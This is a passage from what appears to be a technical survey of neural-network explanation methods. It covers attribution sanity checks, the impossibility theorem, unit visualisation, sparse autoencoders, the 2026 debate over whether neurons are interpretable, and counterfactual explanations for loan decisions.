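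Later work found that passing or failing the randomisation check is weaker evidence than it seems. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depended on the data. Guided Backpropagation also passed when the images contained two objects and only one determined the label. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) showed that maps made from random noise easily score well, and that the check can give a map a high score for changing even when the network's output barely changes. Researchers still use the check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found little similarity between maps before and after randomisation and took this as a sign that its maps show what the model sees. The check cannot support that conclusion, since a noise map would pass too. It is better at ruling methods out, and it doesn't test whether a method that passes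 helps anyone find a real fault.

### Changing the baseline and deleting features

Repeating an attribution with other reasonable baselines or ways of removing features takes little extra work. If the top features change, readers should know which baseline or removal method produced the scores they see. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) tested methods that cover parts of radar images used for flood detection, and reports that the attributions changed with the covering settings.

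A deletion test checks more directly whether the top features matter, by removing them and measuring how far the output falls. The opposite test keeps only the top features and measures how much of the output remains. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) uses both, under the names comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The two tests together also reveal the lenders' rules, because removing one factor cancels only lender A's refusal and keeping just one preserves only lender B's.

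These tests are harder to interpret on large networks. Grey patches may lower a network's output only because its training images had none, so the fall does not prove that the patches covered something important. One early remedy, from 2019, was to retrain the network without the top features. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) recounts that many popular methods did no better on this test than a random choice of features. But retraining produces a different network from the one being explained.

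Deletion has a further weakness in language models, which may have already learned what a passage contains. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, trained three models on a set of security documents and compared how four attribution methods ranked the same passages before and after training. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, the agreement was only 0.34 to 0.56. Once a model has learned a fact, deleting the passage that states it has little effect, so the passage can get a low score even though it supports the answer. The methods were also close to chance at identifying which passages the models had learned. A low score alone therefore does not show whether a passage is irrelevant or the model had already learned its content.

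Trinh and colleagues also found that deletion tests favour methods that work by deletion. ContextCite, for example, did best at predicting the effects of random deletions, which its linear model is fitted to predict. But TracLLM came first in seven of nine settings on a measure based on whether the model still answered correctly. A deletion score is therefore weak evidence for a method that produces its scores by the same kind of deletion.

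### When attribution methods disagree

Methods that pass such checks can still rank the features differently. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees cared mainly about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. Few compared the raw numbers, which mean different things in different methods.

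Krishna and colleagues ran six attribution methods on four datasets. For a classifier of news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words. On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely about larger patches (a rank correlation of 0.90), while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001 over single pixels. On tabular data, the plain gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other, probably because the first pair measures how sensitive the output is to each input, while the second also takes the input's value into account.

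Some disagreement therefore arises only because the methods measure different things. *GRANITE* (2026) holds the type of score and the behaviour under study fixed, and traces the remaining disagreement to how methods remove features and divide up joint effects. It makes sense to compare those settings before deciding that one method is wrong. If the methods still disagree about a feature that matters, one can change that feature and run the network again. In practice, people seldom have a procedure for resolving disagreements. In a second study by Krishna and colleagues, 86% of responses either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or came from people who did not know what to do.

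Agreement is not proof either. For the two lenders, integrated gradients and Shapley values agree perfectly and both miss the difference between the rules.

Attributions can also differ because the models do. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) used 20 datasets to compare models that made the same predictions. In 76.8% of pairs, the three most important features differed in at least one place, and 8.0% of pairs had none of the three in common. These are real differences between models, much like those between the lenders, so it is risky to read an attribution as a fact about the world. If two features are strongly correlated, equally accurate models may rely on either. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking can then be faithful to each model, stable across all of them and complete, meaning that it puts every feature in order. It proposes averaging over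 many models and not ranking features within a correlated group. This suits someone studying the data, but a refused applicant needs to know about the specific model used in their case.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

People often use attributions to predict how changing an input would affect a model's output. For example, an applicant who sees a high score for debt may assume that slightly less debt would help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for a large class of methods, such an inference is not guaranteed to be more accurate than guessing.

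The idea is easiest to see with a single input. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, and consider three networks whose output at 0 is 0:

- The output of the first rises steadily to 0.5 at the input 1 and keeps rising.
- The output of the second reaches 0.5 halfway and stays there.
- The output of the third reaches 1 halfway, falls to 0.5 at the input 1 and keeps falling.

Completeness requires the same attribution for all three, 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. Yet a slightly higher input would raise the output of the first, leave the second unchanged and lower the third. Because the attribution accounts for the whole distance from the baseline, changes in the output far from the input can hide how the output behaves near it.

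The theorem extends this to many inputs. It makes these assumptions:

- The method is complete and linear. Linear here means that if the network is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input gets the score that its own function would give it. Integrated gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear.
- The input in question can vary continuously within a small range, and at least part of the baseline lies outside that range.
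- The models under consideration are varied enough to combine the behaviour in question near the input with many simple piecewise linear shapes elsewhere. Moderately large ReLU networks are.

Now take any rule that looks only at the attribution and decides between two kinds of local behaviour, such as rising and falling. Its sensitivity is the probability that it detects a falling output, and its specificity is the probability that it correctly recognises a rising one, each for the network on which it does worst. The theorem states that

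specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss, which gives 0.5 for each, already reaches this limit. The theorem concerns what a user can infer from the scores, although *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes it as a proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

This is a worst-case result, so real networks may be better behaved. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether attributions could show if raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case, and the choice of baseline affected the results for integrated gradients. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

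The theorem does not cover every case. The gradient reliably describes the effect of sufficiently small changes, and for linear models the usual methods recover the behaviour exactly. The theorem also does not apply to methods that lack completeness or linearity, though such methods are not necessarily reliable. The most general alternative is to run the network on many changed inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, if there is a known limit on how fast the output can change, about 20,000 runs would detect a network's sensitivity to a ten-pixel watermark with a probability above 90% and no false alarms. The two lenders, whose inputs are only 0 or 1, need four runs.

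### From local scores to a global ranking

SHAP software usually offers a bar chart of the most important features overall. Each bar shows the average absolute value of a feature's scores across everyone in the training data. Taking absolute values prevents positive and negative scores from cancelling out, but the average still hides how a feature's influence varies.

Suppose a bankruptcy changes a lender's output by 0.8 for 10 of 1,000 applicants and has no effect on the others, while length of employment changes it by 0.02 for everyone. The averages are 0.008 and 0.02, so employment ranks higher, even though bankruptcy decides ten applications and employment may decide none. A few extreme scores can also raise the ranking of a feature that hardly affects most people. For each of the two lenders, the chart would show the features tied, because over the four possible applicants each feature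 averages 0.125 for A and 0.375 for B.

Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021), in *Summarize with Caution*, found that all ten developers they first interviewed used such rankings, although some knew about the problem. The researchers suggest adding other summaries, such as the range between a feature's highest and lowest scores, which would put bankruptcy well ahead of employment. When seven developers saw several such rankings side by side, they noticed more of the model's complexity and so became less certain that they understood it. They also worried about the time it took to compare the rankings.

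## Visualising what units inside the network respond to

A developer has to look at a network's units to learn what it computes between its inputs and its output. This requires access to the network's internals, so it is mainly work for the people who built the network and for auditors who can inspect all of it.

### Collecting the inputs that activate a unit most

The simplest method uses real examples:

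1. Run the network on a large collection of images or texts and record the unit's activation for each one.
2. Sort the inputs by activation.
3. Show the inputs at the top, marking the patch or word where the activation peaked.
4. Describe what they have in common. Researchers often leave this step to a language model.

For the two lenders, the whole collection consists of four applicants:

| Missed payment (x1) | High debt (x2) | Lender A's unit, ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) | Lender B's unit, ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) |
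|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Lender A's unit gets the label "both factors present" and lender B's gets "neither factor present". The labels show the difference between the two rules, which integrated gradients and Shapley values did not show with the baseline (0,0).

They are less useful for explaining the outcome for the applicant who has both factors. At lender A the unit is active, so a display of active units would show it with its label. At lender B the unit is inactive, so the same display would be empty, even though the refusal depends on the unit being inactive (1 − 0 = 1). Inactive units can also affect the output of large networks, so it makes sense to list those that are active for many similar inputs but not for this one.

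The dataset limits what a developer can find. If lender B kept records only of the applicants it refused, its unit would never be active and would look useless. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) cites earlier research in which the explanations of units changed with the dataset.

In many language models, each unit multiplies two sums, one of which acts as a gate, so its activation can be negative as well as positive. Researchers call the two signs the unit's poles and describe each one separately.

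### Activation maximisation

Real inputs have many properties at once. If the top images all show dogs on grass, the unit may be responding to the dogs, their fur or the grass. Activation maximisation tries to avoid this by building an input from scratch. It searches for the input x that maximises

a(x) − λR(x)

Here a(x) is the unit's activation, R(x) is a penalty for inputs that look unnatural, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The search usually starts from random noise and uses gradient ascent, which repeats this step many times with a small step size η:

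x ← x + η × ∂[a(x) − λR(x)]/∂x

Unlike in training, the weights stay fixed and the input changes.

The penalty affects where the search for Lender A's unit ends. Suppose the inputs can take any value and the penalty is R(x) = x1² + x2². While the unit is active, the gradient for each input is 1 − 2λx_i. Starting from (0.6, 0.6), the search ends at (1,1) if λ is 0.5, and at (2,2), which no applicant could have, if λ is 0.25. With no penalty, the inputs keep growing and the search never ends. The starting point also matters, because at (0,0) the unit is off and its gradient is zero, so the search does not move. A common remedy is to maximise the unit's sum before ReLU.

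For images, a search without a penalty tends to produce fine-grained noise that activates the unit strongly but means nothing to a person. Researchers therefore penalise sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, or shift and rotate the image slightly at every step so that only robust patterns remain. This regularisation makes the result easier to recognise, but the result then partly reflects the researchers' assumptions about what images should look like.

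### How much the synthetic images tell people

Early tests found that synthetic images helped people predict how a unit would respond, but no more than ordinary photographs did. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) showed participants synthetic images or photographs that activated a unit strongly or weakly, then asked which of two new photographs activated it more. Participants were right 82% of the time after seeing synthetic images and 92% after seeing photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. Because the questions also used photographs, the test may have favoured participants who had seen photographs.

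*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) reports a harder test, about cause and effect. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues asked participants which of two patches of a photograph would affect the unit more when covered. Participants were right 60% of the time without any help, 68% with synthetic images, and 66% to 67% with other aids, including photographs. Knowing what activates a unit most therefore helped only modestly in predicting the effect of a particular change.

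The images can also be made to mislead, which matters to an auditor who receives them from a supplier. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Don't Trust Your Eyes* by adding a small circuit to a network. In simplified form, the manipulated unit computes

a(x) = (1 − s(x)) × f(x) + s(x) × d(x)

where s(x) is 0 for photographs and 1 for the kind of image that the search produces. On photographs the unit therefore behaves normally, with activation f(x). During the search, its activation is d(x), which responds to any picture the manipulator chooses, and that picture is what the auditor sees.

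Geirhos and colleagues also studied an unmanipulated network. Synthetic images and photographs that activated the same unit tended to activate different units in earlier layers, so the synthetic image may not show how the unit handles ordinary input. Looking at both kinds of image is safer, and an auditor should choose the photographs independently.

### Polysemantic units and superposition

The best-known polysemantic unit is in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. The synthetic images for this unit showed cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. For years, the standard interpretation, given in AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons*, was that the unit responds to both cats and cars, but not because of any property they share.

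Researchers explained such units by superposition, in which several concepts share a unit. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives the example of a network with 1,000 units, which could represent at most 1,000 concepts if each unit stood for one. Sharing units raises that limit if few of the concepts occur together. If the concepts that share a unit have nothing else in common, a developer who knows one of them cannot infer the rest.

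One way to handle a polysemantic unit is to divide its activations into groups before labelling them. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) splits each polysemantic unit of an image network into several "virtual" units according to the circuits that activate it. *NeuronScope* (2026) does something similar in language models, clustering a unit's activations and labelling each cluster separately. For one unit, it separated passages about causes from certain uses of prepositions.

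### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder goes further and replaces the units with a new set of building blocks. It is a second, smaller network that re-expresses the activations of a layer as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Researchers call the entries of this list features, although they are not parts of the input. If a is the list of activations, the autoencoder computes the features f and then tries to rebuild the activations from them:

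f = ReLU(W_e a + b_e)

â = W_d f + b_d

Training adjusts the weights W_e and W_d and the biases b_e and b_d to minimise

‖a − â‖² + λ Σ f_i

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many features at once. In the version Goedecke describes, a researcher records a language model's activations on a large amount of text, trains the autoencoder on them, collects the texts that activate each feature, and has a person or a language model label each group. Raising or lowering a feature can then change the model's behaviour in predictable ways, which is some evidence that the label is right.

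The assumption that few features are active at once can cause errors. Suppose a layer has two units. Cats activate the first, cars the second and trees both, so the activations are (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1). An autoencoder with three features can have one for each. It will tend to represent (1,1) as a tree rather than as a cat plus a car, because using two features gives a larger penalty (2 instead of about 1.4, if each feature's column in W_d has length 1). This is usually right if cats and cars rarely appear together, but a photograph of a cat on a car also gives (1,1), and the display would indicate a tree.

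The reconstruction is also imperfect. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing one layer's activations with reconstructions from the best autoencoders then available made a language model perform only about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Whatever an autoencoder fails to reconstruct is missing from its list of features, so a developer reading the labels would not know what it was.

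### Attribution graphs

A list of labelled features does not show how they combine to produce an output. An attribution graph does this for a single prompt to a language model. The method in the previous section that traced influence through written reasoning also builds a graph, but there the nodes are pieces of text, while here most of them are features inside the network. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used these graphs to study one of Anthropic's models in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The main steps are:

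1. Train a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing the same activations.
2. Run the model on the prompt and record the active features, together with the part of each layer's output that the transcoder fails to predict.
3. Keep the model's attention patterns fixed and calculate how much each feature adds to the later ones. This is the activation of the earlier feature times the strength of its connection to the later one.
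4. Remove the weak links and group features with similar labels.
5. Change some of the features in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

For a prompt requesting the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph linked Dallas to features for Texas, and those features to Austin. The researchers then replaced the Texas features with those for California, and the model answered Sacramento. This result supported the route through Texas, which the graph alone had only made plausible.

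The graphs do not explain why the model attended to a particular word, because the calculation takes the attention patterns as given. They also show the unpredicted parts of the layers' outputs as unlabelled nodes. Lindsey and colleagues said the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples in a paper naturally come from the successes.

### Testing a label

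A label based on a unit's strongest activations is a hypothesis about everything it responds to. One way to test the label is to sample inputs from the unit's whole range of activations. A unit labelled "dog" may respond weakly to wolves, which would suggest a broader label, or to carpets, which would suggest that it partly detects texture.

Another way to test a label is to give it to a person or a language model that has not seen the examples, and have them predict where the unit will be active in new inputs. The new inputs need to include near misses. If a unit is active on passages about Colorado, almost any sensible label can distinguish those passages from random text, but passages about Utah would show whether the unit responds to Colorado or to the American West.

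Neither test shows whether the unit affects the output. A developer can check this by switching the unit off, which means setting its activation to 0. For the applicant with both factors, switching off lender A's unit changes the output from refusal to approval. Doing the same at lender B has no effect because the unit is already at 0, but setting it to 1 changes the refusal to an approval. A developer who does not know in advance which units affect the output by being at 0 can replace each activation with its average, which is 0.25 for both lenders if the four applicants are equally common. A's output then falls from 1 to 0.25 and B's from 1 to 0.75, so this test detects the effect of both units.

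Labels also need a control, because people are good at finding patterns. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2009 study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analyses of the time found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to human emotions. The paper also cites research in which sparse autoencoders and other methods gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Repeating a labelling procedure on such a network is a useful check, much like the randomisation check for heat maps. If the random network's labels pass the tests equally well, the original labels are little evidence of what the network learned in training.

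### The cat-and-car unit re-examined

In October 2026, Cammarata, one of the researchers who had made the cat-and-car unit famous, withdrew that interpretation. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay written at the AI startup Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the main evidence for superposition and that most units are understandable as they are.

The Chinese technology site Leiphone describes the new analysis in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (2026). Cammarata's team changed the regularisation to keep the search for a synthetic image closer to the activations that real images produce, and also looked at what suppresses the unit. Fox faces, flames, the fronts of cars and V-shaped jets of water from fireboats activated it, while round faces, balls and wheels suppressed it. On this reading, the unit detects V shapes. The cat features in the older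 pictures came from the search itself, which drifted towards cats and dogs because the training data contained so many.

The new label leads to predictions that the old one does not. A jet of water is neither a cat nor a car, so its effect on the unit is good evidence that the unit responds to a V shape. But this is a single unit, and it became famous because it looked so strange. Without it, the case for superposition is weaker, though that doesn't show that other units are simple.

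Cammarata also reinterprets a circuit in which a signal for cars seemed to spread into a group of unrelated dog units. According to Leiphone, these units respond to objects that face the camera and look symmetrical, whether dogs or cars, and later layers separate the two. Cammarata adds that no later unit recovers the car from that combination, although the superposition account would require one to.

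Retraining provides more general evidence. Cammarata reports that changing InceptionV1's architecture, while keeping its size and training data the same, made 99–100% of the units in its last layer easy to interpret, where researchers had once found almost none. In another experiment, the team reduced an early layer from 480 units to 10 and trained the network again. The ten units covered broader categories, whereas they should have responded to a jumble of features if a shortage of units causes superposition. For example, one unit for curves and rings replaced ten that had each detected curves at a particular angle. This is a good test of the theory for simple shapes, but later layers and language models have to represent concepts that are much harder to merge.

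An earlier study, *Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023), suggests otherwise. It tested nine image models with a task like that of Borowski and colleagues, and people found none of the newer models easier to interpret than InceptionV1. The two results may be compatible, because the study used the older visualisations and Cammarata argues that the tools were a large part of the problem. Repeating the experiment with the new images and participants who do not know the hypothesis would help settle the question.

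### How many units in a language model have one job

Cammarata's most widely noticed estimate is that roughly 90% of the neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, have one main function, often alongside minor related ones. About 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI counted only about 1.7% of an older model's units as interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

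The essay calls these audits preliminary and says that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how many of a unit's weaker activations are included. For example, one unit responds most strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines of the period. Counting only the strongest activations, Cammarata estimates that closer to 97% of units are not arbitrary mixtures, though from fairly small samples.

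Cammarata uses the term recursive generalisation for the way a unit's responses branch out during training, like a tree. One unit first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who has watched the unit develop can see that these responses serve a single function, but the label "iy" alone would not lead a reader to expect the last one. A patient researcher can link almost any two inputs by some chain of associations, so a description is more convincing if it is written in advance and predicts how the unit will respond to new text.

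*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to the essay, reports tests of this kind on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, a component called a router sends each token (a word or part of a word) to a few groups of units called experts.

Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert units' activations to zero for each token raised the model's loss, which measures how far off its predictions are, by only 2.9%. This matters for labelling because the strongest activations are also the easiest to describe. Still, a small rise in loss can reflect a larger decline in ability. Bushnaq noted in 2024, when discussing autoencoders, that a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0.

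Next, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier parts of the network activate each unit and how later parts use its output. Most units had a single role or one role that accounted for the great majority of their effect, though they accept that some units are genuinely polysemantic.

Finally, AI agents wrote a short description of each unit they studied, and a second model had to work from the description alone:

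- It could tell passages that activated the unit from random text with 95% accuracy.
- When the researchers switched the unit off and replaced its strong activations with simulated ones, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage to the model's predictions.
- It wrote texts that activated the units more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The second result is the most informative because it measures whether the description captures what the rest of the model uses from the unit. The first is a fairly easy test, since random text contains few passages that almost fit the description. All three results mainly cover strong activations, so they provide less evidence about weak ones, where the descriptions are least precise.

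Independent work by Shone and Dunlap, who were in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, supports part of the argument. Their paper, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), examines what units add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One unit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to text about two seemingly unrelated subjects, a password-cracking tool and the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds the name "John", for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. An automated description of what activates the unit did not mention the name. Units added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases sampled. This differs from Cammarata's measure, because a unit can add one concept at a time and still have several functions. The paper also reports that units help an auditor find hidden behaviours in models.

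Gong, Lai and colleagues also conclude that the overlaps are not random. In *Signal in the Noise*, they found that similar polysemantic structures occur in different language models and influence their behaviour. Different models would be unlikely to combine the same concepts if they did so arbitrarily. But the researchers describe the associations as not yet fully intelligible, so even a consistent pattern may not have a label that makes sense to a reader.

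### The objections

*Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives three critics' reactions to Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch and said it did not make the underlying problems easier. The companion paper, published about three weeks later, partly answers Potts's first complaint by adding experiments, although its main results come from one model.

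Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how leading models work, and objected that the essay misleads the public about the state of the field. His figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be true, because a label describes what a unit responds to, but understanding the model also requires knowing how its units work together to produce an answer. For lender A, there is only one unit, so the label is nearly the whole explanation.

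Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but said it did not significantly change the picture of the field. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports that Nanda also thinks the essay stretches the word "readable" too far. The growth from "iy" to "do it yourself" shows why the definition is disputed. Cammarata has since acknowledged that some readers took the claims too far, that the claims are not a full solution, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of units matter.

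The open models in these studies may not be representative either. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) expects at least some of Goodfire's methods to transfer but notes that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether they work on models with unpublished architectures.

### Counting the units across 23 models

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, November 2026) tested whether the result about weak activations holds more widely, using 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The study fixed the permitted rise in loss at Goodfire's 2.9% and measured how many units each model had to keep for each token. Seventeen of the models were dense, meaning they use all their units for every token.

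Larger models needed a smaller share of their units in all four dense families. In Gemma 3, Google's family of open models, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 model has about 36 times as many units as the smallest, so the number it needed rose from about 14,000 per token to about 286,000. The other families showed the same pattern to different degrees:

| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Units needed per token | Increase |
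|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Even the 21.5% is well above the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept. Part of the difference arises because their count excludes the model's shared expert, which processes every token and which they left untouched. When the shared expert is included, inneratom-ai found that their rule keeps about 18% of the active units. When the study ranked all the active units together, 12% were enough.

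The router may also make units look more selective than they are. If it sends mostly similar tokens to an expert, that expert's units will seem to specialise even if they would respond to many other kinds of token. In two mixture-of-experts models, units looked almost as selective when a standard clustering method, rather than the router, grouped the tokens, which suggests that the grouping explains much of the apparent selectivity. The study did not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

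None of this tests whether each unit has one main job. A model could need 286,000 units per token and still have a clear label for each, and inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study to test the 90% estimate. Even if the estimate were right, a person reading one label per second would need more than three days to get through the units behind a single token, so a developer still has to select the few that matter for the behaviour in question. According to inneratom-ai, the research group Transluce showed in November 2025 that circuits built directly from units can be both small and faithful, so this selection may not require a sparse autoencoder.

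## Generating counterfactual explanations and checking them

A counterfactual explanation is more useful than a unit's label to an applicant who wants to know what would have led to approval. Producing one does not require understanding the network's units, because a program only has to run the network on altered versions of the application until one gets a different output. Many altered versions will change the output, and the difficulty is choosing among them.

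### Searching for the nearest change

The standard formula comes from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017). For an input x and a desired output y′, the program searches for the changed input x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises the difference between f(x′), the network's output for the changed input, and the desired output y′. The second term is the distance between the changed input and the original. λ sets how much the first term counts relative to the second. If λ is too low, the best solution is to change nothing and accept the wrong output, so Wachter and colleagues solve the problem repeatedly, raising λ until the output is close enough to y′. As in activation maximisation, the weights stay fixed and the gradient changes the input.

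For the two lenders, the desired output is 0 (approval), and the distance can simply be the number of factors that change. The applicant starts at (1,1):

| Changed input | Distance | Lender A: output | Lender A: total | Lender B: output | Lender B: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1), no change | 0 | 1 | λ | 1 | λ |
| (0,1) or (1,0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | λ + 1 |
| (0,0) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

If λ is 1.5, the search succeeds at lender A, where changing one factor gives a total of 1. At lender B it returns the original application, because 1.5 is less than 2. If λ is above 2, the search also succeeds at lender B, where it finds (0,0).

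Lender A's refusal therefore has two equally near counterfactuals. The applicant would have got the loan without the missed payment, and would also have got it without the high debt. Both are true, but each omits a factor that was just as necessary for the refusal. Lender B's refusal has only one counterfactual, in which the applicant has neither the missed payment nor the high debt. Because it mentions both factors, a reader could easily conclude that the refusal required both, when either would have been enough.

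A gradient search can miss these counterfactuals. At lender B the gradient at (1,1) is zero, so a search that starts from the application never moves. Wachter and colleagues start each run from different random values and keep the best result, but a failed search does not prove that no counterfactual exists. At lender A, a search that allows fractions and uses squared distances ends near (0.5, 0.5), which means half a missed payment. Rounding both values up gives the refused application again. The first check is therefore to run the network on the rounded version that the reader will see.

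### How the distance decides the answer

Real applications mix units such as dollars and years, so the distance needs a common scale. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median gap between people's values and the middle value:

d(x, x′) = Σ_k |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

Changing a feature that varies widely between people then adds little to the total distance. Adding up absolute differences also tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

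To show how much the distance matters, they trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, their entrance exam score and their race. They then asked what would have given each student an average prediction. For one white student whose prediction was above average, the answers were:

| Distance | Grade average | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| (Original values) | 3.7 | 48.0 |
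| Squared differences, no scaling | −1.6 | 45.9 |
| Squared differences, scaled by standard deviation | 3.5 | 33.1 |
| Absolute differences, scaled by MAD | 3.7 | 32.4 |

The network and the student are the same in every row. A negative grade average is clearly impossible, but the last two answers both look reasonable, and a reader who sees only one of them cannot tell that it depends on the choice of distance measure.

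The example also shows that counterfactuals can reveal discrimination. For both black students in the sample, the nearest counterfactual included changing their race to white, so the network's prediction depended on race. For the three white students, the MAD-scaled counterfactual changed only the exam score, even though the same network made the predictions. A counterfactual that doesn't change race is therefore not evidence that race was irrelevant.

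### Asking for several answers

One way to deal with multiple answers is to show several of them. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, present a method called DiCE, which searches for k counterfactuals c_1 to c_k together by minimising

(1/k) Σ loss(f(c_i), y′) + (λ₁/k) Σ d(c_i, x) − λ₂ det(K)

The first two terms are averages of Wachter and colleagues' two terms. The last term rewards diversity through det(K), the determinant of a table K whose entries are 1 / (1 + d(c_i, c_j)). The determinant grows as the counterfactuals move apart. For two counterfactuals at distance d, it is 1 − 1/(1 + d)², so identical answers get 0. Lender A's two nearest answers differ in both factors, so d is 2 and they get about 0.89. Lender B has only one valid answer, so the reward cannot help there.

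In DiCE, Mothilal and colleagues also replace the squared error with a hinge loss. Minimising squared error keeps changing the input until the output is exactly 1, even if anything above 0.5 would mean approval, so the changes are larger than necessary. The hinge loss falls to zero once the network gives the desired output a probability of about 73%. A last step undoes small numerical changes that turn out to be unnecessary.

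Tests of the method used data on income, bail and two kinds of credit. Nearly all of its counterfactuals were valid and distinct, even in sets of ten, while methods without a diversity term produced more duplicates as the number requested grew. But diverse counterfactuals are further from the original input.

Some of the counterfactuals were useless as advice. Being married would have raised one person's predicted income, and being white would have changed the prediction for one bail applicant. Mothilal and colleagues expect users to exclude such features from the search. That makes sense for the applicant, but it hides the model's dependence on those features, so an auditor needs to see the unrestricted results.

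### Restricting the search to possible changes

In *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018) build such restrictions into the search. They mark some features, such as age, as fixed, and others as able to change in only one direction, since people can gain a doctorate but not lose one. An integer programming solver, which searches over whole-number choices, then finds the easiest permitted change that would alter the decision, or proves that none exists. In their experiments this took less than a tenth of a second. The method can also list several sufficient sets of changes. But the guarantee holds only for linear models, and only for the changes that the developer has thought to permit.

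Proof that no change within the applicant's control would reverse the decision can matter more than advice on what to change. At lender B, an applicant with a recent missed payment will still be refused after paying off the debt, and has to wait until the missed payment no longer counts as recent. An explanation that only listed the debt and the missed payment as factors would be true, but it would not tell the applicant that paying off the debt is not enough, which is the most important fact.

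A change can also be permissible for each feature separately but lead to a combination that hardly anyone has. Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019), in *FACE*, argue that such points are doubly risky: there is no precedent for reaching them, and networks are less reliable where they have seen little data. An applicant who reaches one may get the loan and then default. FACE therefore only proposes real cases from the training data:

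1. Connect each case to others that resemble it.
2. Give a connection a higher cost if it is long or passes through a region with few cases.
3. Remove connections that are impossible, such as those to a younger age.
4. Find the cheapest route from the applicant to a case that the network approves with enough confidence.

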